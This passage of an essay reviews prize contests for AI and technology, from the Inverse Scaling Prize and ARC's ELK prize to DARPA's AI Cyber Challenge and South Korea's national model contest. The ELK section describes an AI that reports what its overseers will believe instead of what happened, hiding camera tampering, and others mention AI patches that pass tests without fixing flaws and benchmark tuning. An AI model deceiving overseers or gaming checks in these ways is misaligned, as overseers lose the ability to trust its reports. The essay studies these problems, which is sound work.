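The organisers of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* contest first held a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and said the main contest would begin once researchers had conclusively beaten them. The project's page lists a Google Brain model from October 2018 whose accuracy fell from 98.8 per cent on ordinary pictures to 2.5 per cent under the most effective attack. Years later the page still described the warm-up as "currently underway". The project's entry in the software index Good First Issue, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last change to the code to September 2020. The main contest seems never to have started. The organisers had required researchers to first meet the kind of restricted target that the main contest's better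 target was meant to replace.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reused the bird-and-bicycle pictures to train and test a new defence. A later contest, which the organisers describe in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), also dropped the pixel limit but asked for attacks rather than defences. Attacks are much easier to judge, because one picture can prove that an attack works, whereas a defence that has passed every test could still fail on a new picture.

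### Tasks that larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022-23 also asked entrants for failures, in this case tasks on which language models get worse as developers train larger ones on more text. Models generally improve with such scaling, and the organisers wanted the exceptions because a failure that grows with size could become serious in future systems. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest.

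Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers, an argument that the task mattered, and results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The organisers then tested the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which worked like a hidden test set, so entrants could not win with questions that happened to confuse only GPT-3. The organisers also paid people to check the answers, because an entrant could make larger models appear to do worse by marking right answers wrong.

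The $250,000 fund included a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and ten third prizes of $5,000 each. After 99 entries in two rounds, the judges awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, but no grand or second prizes. They thought no entry had shown convincingly enough that the failure it demonstrated would matter in the real world. As a result, more than three-quarters of the money went unawarded.

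In one winning task, models had to round 93786.33378597 to two significant figures, choosing between 94000 and 93786.33. Small models chose at random. Many larger ones had learned to round, but they rounded to two decimal places instead and chose 93786.33.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested all 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, which took about five times as much computing to train as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. They suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, which medium-sized models have learned to do and large ones have learned to ignore.

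A simplified example shows how this produces a misleading trend. Suppose a model does the real task on a share *T* of two-choice questions. On each of the others, it does the distractor task with probability *D* and otherwise guesses. The distractor task always gives the wrong answer, so the model's accuracy is *T* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *D*)/2.

| Invented model | *T* | *D* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
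| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.8 | 91% |

An entrant who could test only the small and medium models would honestly report a steep decline.

On several of the tasks where the trend reversed, the largest version of PaLM still did no better than the smallest, so the reversals did not mean that PaLM had solved the tasks. On the remaining four tasks, a single worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline, which suggests that the models had partly misunderstood what people wanted. OpenAI's later GPT-4 was nearly perfect on one of the winning tasks, simple algebra with misleading examples, but it still corrected a spelling mistake that its instructions told it to copy.

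The target was a trend among existing models, but the purpose concerned future ones. It would have been hard to ask for anything else in 2022, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that even the direction of a trend may not last. For $55,000 in prizes, the contest produced good evidence of that, along with test questions that others reused. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern elsewhere. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, though with that many problems some will look this way by chance.

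### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety target is flawed if larger models score better on it without any work on safety. A prize based on such a target would tend to go to whoever had the most capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety.

The researchers gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of general ability and combined the results into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order and −100 per cent means the reverse. For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests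 was 67.5 per cent.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Attacks within a pixel limit (image models) | Still labels pictures correctly | −41.8% |
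| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability or with the amount of computing used in training. Scores on the pixel-limit test did not, so it measured something that image models did not gain automatically as they improved. But Gilmer and colleagues had good reason to think the test matched few real threats. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation is not enough to make a target worth paying for.

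Their clearest example concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time, it equals

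(*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*).

Only the first part of the Brier score concerns calibration. If model A is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. If model B is always 85 per cent confident but is right 95 per cent of the time, it scores 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Lower scores are better, so a prize for the best Brier score would go to model B, which is worse calibrated but is right more often. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure based on the first part alone.

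It's fair to object that a model that avoids falsehoods is safer to rely on, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues reply that if this property improves with scale anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. That is a reasonable way to choose what to fund, but it depends on the trend continuing, and the Inverse Scaling Prize showed that trends can reverse. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

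A simpler remedy is for the sponsor to give every entrant the same model and pay for the improvement. Ren and colleagues are sceptical of this as an informal norm among researchers, who tend to ignore it in later work, but a contest organiser can make it a condition of entry.

### Paying for ideas that nobody can test

All these targets need somebody who can recognise a mistake. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for work on cases where nobody can. ARC was founded by Paul Christiano, one of the people behind the bird-or-bicycle contest. The problem it posed was "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), or getting a model to report honestly what it knows.

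The forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* briefly explains ARC's standard example, an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through cameras and reward the AI for answers that seem true. The AI might learn to report what has happened to the diamond, or it might learn to predict what people will believe after watching the video. Both approaches give the same answers unless somebody has tampered with the cameras, and in that case the people giving the rewards don't know which answer is right. A hidden test set would not help, because nobody could supply the correct answers for those cases.

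According to *Prizes for ELK proposals* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an entrant earned $5,000 for describing a training method that could handle all the counterexamples ARC had published, so that reviewers would need a new one to defeat it. The method did not have to solve the problem. A promising idea that ARC had not considered could earn up to $50,000.

In one of the winning proposals, Sam Marks imagined a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera to show a picture of the untouched diamond. The robber raises it faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. Events in the room are almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, so an honest model's answers should be too. A model that predicts people's beliefs would suddenly switch from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. Marks proposed penalising such sudden changes.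 ARC's new counterexample was a model that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting the word "not" is a small change to a sentence but a large change in what it describes, so an honest model's answers could also change suddenly.

The Alignment Research Center assessed a first batch of 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them. Its *ELK prize results* reports final figures of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 (none of $50,000) and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

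The ELK prize was poor value as a way of buying solutions. Reviewers found counterexamples to all the main types of proposal, and even a proposal with no known counterexample might have had one they had not thought of yet. ARC welcomed some new perspectives and tricks, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. Its later work on ELK centred on its own problem of how to formalise a type of reasoning about independence.

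But ARC had also said that a major purpose of the prize was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. About $1,400 per proposal is cheap if even a few entrants went on to work in the field. There is little evidence on whether any did. One winner who was new to the forum LessWrong wrote in a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award "makes me want to try harder". Other winners, such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, already worked on AI safety. A sponsor that wants to help newcomers contribute should count how many are still working on the subject a few years later.

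The judging relied heavily on opinion. ARC admitted that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It reduced the harm by publishing its counterexamples, answering questions about rough outlines and awarding many small prizes. A wrong decision cost an entrant a few thousand dollars, whereas Harrison's dispute with the Longitude Commissioners was over £20,000 and decades of work.

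### Flaws with an answer key

Security flaws in software are easier to test for because an organiser can plant them. DARPA did this in its AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, which had $29.5 million in prizes. Entrants built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

The organisers knew where the flaws were because they had added them to real programs themselves. Most of the flaws were newly written, though inspired by past ones, so AI models could not simply have memorised the answers during training. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the final in *SoK*. They include organisers and members of three finalist teams, among them the winners, which gave them excellent access but also a stake in the results.

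| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether somebody else's report of a flaw is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The weights reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. Early submissions earned more than late ones. The winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), explains that the organisers then multiplied the points for each challenge by an accuracy factor. A team lost 6 per cent if half of its submissions were wrong and 13 per cent if three-fifths were. Those figures fit a factor of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. By that formula, a team that was right only a quarter of the time would lose 32 per cent, so the penalty was small for occasional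 wrong guesses but rose steeply as they became more frequent. Theori, a security company, lost 16.3 points to this penalty and missed second place by 8.7.

*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor's calculation that an entry that did nothing would have come third in DARPA's previous contest of this type, in 2016. Such an entry would have scored zero in the AI Cyber Challenge.

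*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers also checked patches by hand, since a patch can prevent a crash without repairing its cause. When Zhang and colleagues tried two AI tools on the planted flaws, experts rejected 38 per cent of one tool's patches and 46 per cent of the other's, although all of these had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without correcting the cause. A target based only on automatic tests would have rewarded many such patches.

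DARPA revised the rules between rounds, as it had in its driverless vehicle races. In the semi-final, a team had to prove that a flaw existed before it could earn points for a patch, which disadvantaged teams that were better at patching. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. The counts below are totals across all teams. The semi-final counts come from DARPA, and the final counts come from its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The number of flaws planted in the semi-final is calculated from DARPA's percentages.

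| | Semi-final, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 | 54 |
| Patched | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The real flaws, which the programs already had, are harder to count because there was no answer key. DARPA initially reported 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that independent engineers reproduced 27 possible flaws, but that some did not count as security problems under the affected project's own policy and developers had already fixed others.

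The planted flaws may also have been easier to repair than real ones. The systems did about equally well on planted flaws in C and Java code. But Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides from the runner-up's website, shows patches for 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they are a reason to report results for planted and real flaws separately.

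Zhang and colleagues found that one standard technique, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until it fails, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They estimate that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The second- and third-placed teams stopped making progress partway through the 143-hour final, probably because one large program filled their disks. Team Atlanta kept making progress and won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4. The score therefore reflected reliability at least as much as skill at finding flaws, which is reasonable for a tool meant for real use.

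Planting works only for harms that people understand well enough to imitate. A sponsor could try it on ARC's problem by training a model to lie about a known fact and paying whoever detects the lie. But a lie deliberately trained into a model may be easier to detect than one the model learned by itself, and nobody could check this without already having a solution.

### Making the tools usable

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and all seven did. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found the systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams more than half a year later, because each depended on its team's own infrastructure. The score did not depend on how easily anyone else could install the system. DARPA had also given each finalist $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models, a budget that a volunteer maintaining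 a small program does not have.

Chin and colleagues built a common platform for running the systems. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took it on in April 2026.

DARPA and its partners had partly foreseen the problem. At the final in August 2025, they announced another $1.4 million in prizes. The Record reports that the money would go to teams that showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. These prizes reward deployment, which the main contest left out, and resemble Heidi Williams's suggestion of tying payment to adoption. But deployment doesn't guarantee safer software, because a team could install a system that finds nothing or overwhelms the project's developers with false alarms.

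A better measure would be the number of flaws that developers confirm and fix, and some of those figures now exist. Woeste reports that by 2026 the team FuzzingBrain had found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which developers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta had found 25, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed, and a third team had found 22. The total of 109 reported flaws is more than four times the 25 real ones that Zhang and colleagues counted in the final. The contest is not the only reason for the increase, because general-purpose AI models also became much better at this work in early 2026. But these teams are still using and improving what they built for the contest, which few of the car makers or Netflix entrants were doing three years after their prizes.

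A prize for confirmed fixes would still need to weight them by severity. Otherwise, entrants could earn more from dozens of trivial flaws than from one that would let someone shut down a hospital.

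## Government AI programmes: South Korea's model contest and the US Genesis Mission

A government can also use a target to decide which AI developers to keep supporting. In June 2025 South Korea launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies and public bodies can adapt to their needs. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

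*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the purpose of South Korea's contest as a model that Korean organisations can train, modify and run without depending on a foreign AI company. Fifteen consortia applied, and the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The ministry planned to evaluate them about every six months, drop one each time and pick two winners at the end of 2026. It supplied the teams with computing power and data, and offered money to recruit researchers from abroad.

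South Korea's model contest is a milestone programme that eliminates teams in rounds. A team that is eliminated also loses the chips it would need to prove the judges wrong, so the rules of each round matter more than they would in a prize that anyone can enter again the next year.

### Ninety-five per cent of what

The target depends on which models count as leading, which test compares them and when. One widely quoted test is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a private company in San Francisco calculates from nine evaluations of coding, scientific reasoning and other skills. Kan and colleagues observe that a gap of ten points or more on the index has almost always marked a step change in ability, such as the one between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

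Suppose the world's best model scores 50 when a contest begins, and one such step raises the top score to 60. Both figures are invented, but the best Korean entry did score 47 in August 2026.

| | Leading score | 95% target | What a score of 47 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 47.5 | 94% of the leader |
| One step later | 60 | 57 | 78% of the leader |

A team that had almost met the target would now be ten points short, even though its own score had not fallen. To keep pace with the target, it would have to gain 9.5 points for every ten the leader gained, with far less money. Kan and colleagues put the Korean government's whole budget for the contest at about $350 million, which they call a rounding error compared with the budgets of American laboratories.

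There is still a good case for a relative target. If Korea had set its target at the best score of June 2025, a team could have met it in 2027 with an outdated model. But a sponsor that sets a relative target commits to matching someone else's progress, and the cost may rise well beyond its budget.

A target set as a percentage of the leading model's score also means different things on different tests. If the leading model answers 98 per cent of a test's questions correctly, a model that answers 93.1 per cent meets the 95 per cent target but makes almost three and a half times as many mistakes. A hospital or a bank would notice that difference.

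The target defined the goal of South Korea's contest, but teams stayed in based on their scores out of 100. The ministry planned to keep three of the four teams in the second round, however far all four were behind the leading models.

### From scratch, down to the eyes and ears

The first results came in January 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, LG AI Research led with 90.2 points, and the five teams averaged 79.7. The ministry eliminated NC AI because of its scores. Naver Cloud passed the benchmark evaluation, but the ministry eliminated it too because its model was not original enough.

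Naver had used both the design and the trained weights of encoders from Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba releases openly. An encoder turns pictures or sound into numbers that the main language model can process, and its weights are the values it learns in training. Critics quoted by Digital Today said that borrowing an encoder might be like borrowing eyes or ears, but taking the weights meant borrowing another model's intelligence.

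The ministry's guidance had defined an independent model as a domestic one whose developer carries out everything from design to pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), as opposed to one made by fine-tuning an overseas model. This definition clearly excludes a renamed copy of Qwen, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a new language model with a borrowed part attached. Kan and colleagues report that the ministry decided only after teams had submitted their models that foreign designs were acceptable, but that teams had to train even auxiliary parts from scratch, starting with newly initialised weights.

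Two Korean professors interviewed by Digital Today disagreed about whether this was the right test. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University found the decision predictable, because a model meant for national infrastructure should not carry a risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thought the legal right to modify and operate a model mattered more than who had trained each part. By that standard, Naver had a reasonable defence, since the encoders' licence did not restrict it.

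Naver also maintained that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. If so, the borrowed parts created little dependence on Alibaba, and Naver could easily have complied if the ministry had stated the rule before the deadline. By the definition used for Feynman's prizes, Naver was gaming the target only if the ministry would have rejected borrowed weights all along, and the ministry does not seem to have decided this until it saw the entries. Even Seong-yeop Lee thought the government might need to spell out its criteria for independence as concretely as possible.

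The ministry had planned to drop only one team at this stage, so it opened the empty place to earlier applicants and other qualified companies. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, a large internet company, declined to apply. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff that the ministry had rejected in the original selection. The rule change drew complaints about fairness, as did Motif's next result.

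### Sixteen points become four

The four teams submitted new models for the second round, and on 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that it had eliminated Motif. The team's model, Motif 3, had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, reports that this made it tenth in the world and the best model from outside the United States and China.

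The full scores come from 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, a report for the news site iNews24.

| Team | Index score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

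The index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and Motif received 11.9 of them. Its index score to one decimal place was 47.4, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, and a quarter of that is 11.85. SK Telecom's index score of 35 should by the same rule have earned 8.75 points, and its published scores imply 8.8. So the ministry appears to have multiplied every index score by 25/100. This is an inference from the published figures, but it fits both teams. Motif's lead over LG then shrinks to

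(47 − 31) × 25/100 = 4 points.

The formula gives full marks for an index score of 100, but the tenth-best model in the world scored 47. Most of the 25 points were therefore out of reach, and all four teams scored between about 8 and 12. A component's influence on the ranking depends on how much the entrants' scores on it differ, and that spread can be much smaller than the number of points available.

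| Component | Who assessed it | Points on offer | Gap between best and worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | A private American company | 25 | About 4 |
| Korean benchmark | The National Information Society Agency (NIA) | 15 | 0.7 |
| Expert review | Ten outside specialists | 35 | 2.4 |
| Specialist users | People who work with AI | 15 | 3.2 |
| Public panel | 185 members of the public | 10 | 1.9 |

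The experts could award the most points, but their scores separated the teams by only 2.4 points. The two groups of users could award 25 points in total, and their scores separated the teams by 5. Recalculating the totals shows that the users' scores were decisive, although Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the ministry's briefing that it was hard to call any one category decisive (안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*).

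| Scoring rule | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the ministry scored it | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Without the experts | 41.3 | 40.8 | 39.5 | 38.7 | Motif |
| Without the users | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 | LG |
| Best index score earns all 25 points | About 80 | About 80 | About 78 | About 79 | LG |

Without the users' scores, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage. It would also have kept its government support, and another company would have lost it, if the ministry had scaled the index so that the best entrant received full marks and left every other score unchanged. Ryu was right on the narrower point that the public panel made no difference, because Motif would still have come last without it. The teams might have built different models under different rules, so the recalculation can't establish who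 would have won such a contest.

### Motif's objection and the replies to it

Motif filed an objection on 25 August and made it public two days later. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the company asked for detailed scores and a reassessment, but not for a place in the third round. It also questioned the formula that had narrowed its lead and asked whether users had known which company's model they were testing.

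The ministry replied that the project was meant to produce models that performed well and that people would use, so it had raised the points for usability in the expert review from 10 to 15. It said that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them beforehand, and that no team had objected to the final version. This is a strong answer to a complaint about the weights, and stronger than any the Longitude Commissioners could have given Harrison when he objected to making copies of his watch.

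Another defence came from Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, in the column 이 (2026), *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*. He pointed out that the index tests only English text and that Motif came last on the Korean agency's benchmark. Because nobody knows quite what a gap of a given size on the index means, he considered shrinking it a sensible correction. He also warned that if the index alone chose the national champion, every team would work only on the index, and Korea would be spending public money to raise its models' rank on a foreign company's leaderboard.

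The last argument is persuasive and a fair application of Goodhart's law. The argument about uncertainty is weaker. If the ministry wanted to discount the index for imprecision, it could have estimated that imprecision and chosen a scale to match. Dividing by 100 shrinks every gap by the same factor, whether or not the gap is reliable. The Korean benchmark is also weak evidence against Motif, which was only 0.7 points behind the best team on it.

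Kan and colleagues, by contrast, found it "baffling" that Motif came last. They complained that the experts had scored teams on vague qualities such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which seemed to favour large companies. They had also heard that reviewers feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, even though the contest required teams to publish their technology.

The published scores show how many points each judge gave but not why, so neither side can use them to settle the matter. In *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026), a rival team also said that nobody could tell how the ministry had chosen the experts or what they had marked. The team was therefore wary of giving benchmarks less weight, because judgements that outsiders could not check would then count for even more.

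### Tuning a model to the test

AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, had announced on LinkedIn that it was the only data partner for Motif 3. Other rivals suspected Motif of "benchmaxxing", or choosing data and training methods to raise a model's score on a particular benchmark. One challenged Motif to publish its scores from before and after the collaboration. Motif replied that it had been trying to improve the model's work as an agent, not only its benchmark scores.

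The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence that the model had systematically memorised the test or been fitted too closely to it, so the ministry left the allegation out of the scoring. But 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, quotes an industry source who points out that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers. Those can reveal a memorised answer but not which data the developer bought or why.

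Nobody has shown that Motif broke a rule, and training a model on the kinds of task it will face is ordinary engineering. If the training made Motif 3 better at those tasks in general, the index worked as a target should, but if it helped only on the index, the result was at best a narrow solution. The ministry could have distinguished these cases with a hidden test set of new tasks of the same kind, which would have been more useful than trying to establish what Motif intended.

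### Judges who can see the label

Motif had good reason to ask about blind testing, because in both rounds the ministry had let users see whose model they were testing. According to *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* (이, 2026), the ministry reasoned that people could identify a model from its replies, so hiding the names would achieve little.

Hiding the models' names can reduce bias even if a specialist could identify a model by asking the right questions, because a member of the public who gives it a few everyday tasks may never try. SK Telecom and LG are household names in Korea, and Motif was 18 months old, but that does not prove that Motif lost points because of its name. The specialist users marked it down too, perhaps because they found it harder to use. The ministry could have measured the effect of the names by hiding them from half the panel and comparing the two sets of scores.

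On 10 September the ministry's agency dismissed the objection. The notice gave no reasons, according to *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026), although the ministry promised to explain its decision to Motif separately. An official had already said that the review would focus on whether the procedure had been improper, so Motif was unlikely to get a ruling on whether the formula made sense.

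Some of its criticisms had an effect anyway. The ministry published all the scores on 27 August after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. 김 (2026) reports in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* that by early November the ministry and the remaining teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names in the third round.

### The minister's doubts

On the day Motif published its objection, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether a year-and-a-half-old evaluation system was still valid when AI trends changed every three to six months. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, reports that the ministry planned to set a "moving target" for the third round together with the teams. The ministry's stated reason was the rapid shift towards agents, difficult reasoning and coding.

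DARPA also changed its targets between rounds, but it published rules for each race. The Korean ministry expects to choose its two finalists in February 2027, and in November it was still discussing how to test the models. A team can't design for a condition that it learns about three months before the deadline, particularly if meeting it requires new training data. Teams that help set the target understand the technology, but each has a reason to argue for whatever its own model does best. After the second round, one of the three remaining teams, all of which had scored lower than Motif on benchmarks, said that benchmarks should count for less.

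In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University argued for stating the usability targets and milestones in advance. Other experts in the article suggested measuring a model's response speed, running cost and compatibility with other software. They also wanted the ministry to record the exact version it tested, because the interface and tools around a model affect how usable it seems. The ARC Prize organisers had found the same effect from the software around GPT-6 Astra.

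The National Assembly's research service proposed looking at how many people and companies use the models. This measure is closest to the contest's purpose, but Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University warned that Korea lacks the data to measure usage objectively. A ministry that wants to reward adoption would first have to collect that data. It would also have to exclude customers in the developer's own business group, because a conglomerate could otherwise win by installing its model in its subsidiaries.

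Meanwhile, the government has started planning a separate programme to develop frontier models. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, gives its budget as 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027, ten times what Kan and colleagues estimate for the original contest. Officials acknowledged that AI had changed dramatically since they set the 95 per cent target, particularly after Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Bae now says the original contest aims to bring Korean models closer to the open models used around the world, and that many industries need cheaper, more specialised systems rather than the largest ones.

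That purpose is sensible, but it is a different one. A company choosing a model to run its machinery cares about price, security and reliability, and may not care much whether the model reaches 95 per cent of Anthropic's latest score. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was unimpressed by the explanation that the leading AI developers had advanced. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had been advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

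Han has a point, because anyone who sets a target relative to the leaders has to assume how fast they will advance. The ministry could have published that assumption in 2025 and said what it would do if the leaders advanced faster. The frontier programme will need the same kind of forecast. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the original contest had also been meant to produce a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

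The contest may still have been worth the money. Kan and colleagues estimate that training Motif 3, including experiments, used about $15 million of computing, and they call it the best open model from outside China. They think its success shows that many countries could afford to train a competitive model. The company that trained Motif 3 got into the contest only because the ministry had disqualified Naver, and it was out of the contest six months later.

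### Credits and discoveries in the Genesis Mission

The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in 2025, is looser than South Korea's contest. The Department of Energy runs it and has published a list of scientific and technical challenges for researchers to work on using AI. It does not place teams in a single ranking and drop one each round, as the Korean contest does.

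The two programmes also differ in who supplies the resources. Korea gives chips to the developers it selects, whereas *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes American firms contributing resources in the hope of earning revenue later. In July 2026 Google promised researchers $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units in which companies charge for using their models). One executive, whose company works with the government, called the arrangement "less about money" and more about building something together.

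The $40 million measures how much computing Google is offering, and a researcher could use all of it without discovering anything. Some of OpenAI's figures on its automated research intern had the same weakness, because they counted the agents' working days. For a programme meant to speed up science, the useful comparison is with how long the work would have taken without AI. That is hard to establish, because nobody solves the same open problem twice. The department could ask independent scientists to estimate that time before each project starts, or give some teams the AI tools later than others and compare their progress.

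*Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy announced $159 million in second-phase project awards in October. Funding in phases gives a sponsor a natural point for that kind of comparison, but the comparison is much less informative if only applicants for second-phase money report on the first phase.

### A quantum computer that is scientifically relevant

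The department's quantum competition is closer to a traditional prize. According to Graham (2026), in *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*, it offers up to $215 million to American firms that reach certain milestones towards the first "fault-tolerant, scientifically relevant quantum computer". The Korean ministry supports a team first and judges it six months later, whereas the department pays after a firm reaches a milestone, so a firm that misses one bears more of the loss. If a milestone is a fixed standard, one firm's success need not eliminate another, and the sponsor doesn't have to decide how many points a gap between two firms is worth.

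A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are easily disturbed. A fault-tolerant machine spreads each piece of information over many qubits so that it can correct errors as it runs. Longer calculations need better correction. If each operation fails with probability *p*, and failures are independent, a calculation with a million operations has a probability of (1 − *p*)^1,000,000 of finishing without an error.

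| Chance of an error per operation | Chance of an error-free calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |

"Fault-tolerant" can therefore be tested only if the sponsor specifies an error rate and a length of calculation, both of which an engineer can measure. Ideally, the department chooses the calculation and the firm does not see it beforehand, because a firm that chooses its own will pick one that suits its machine.

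The requirement that the work be "scientifically relevant" calls for judgement, but it guards against a machine that corrects its errors well and calculates nothing useful. The department runs national laboratories whose scientists might use such a computer, so it could ask them to name the problems in advance and check the results.

Those scientists would also have to choose a baseline, because a quantum computer is of little use to them if a conventional one can solve the same problem more cheaply. Conventional computers and their methods keep improving, so this part of the target is relative, like Korea's 95 per cent. In ARPA's speech programme of the 1970s, each laboratory could choose a language that made its task easier. A quantum firm could gain a similar advantage by comparing its machine with a conventional computer running an old method. The department can prevent that by inviting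 specialists in conventional computing to attempt the same problem before it pays.

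## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Genesis Mission is too new to have results worth comparing, so this table leaves it out.
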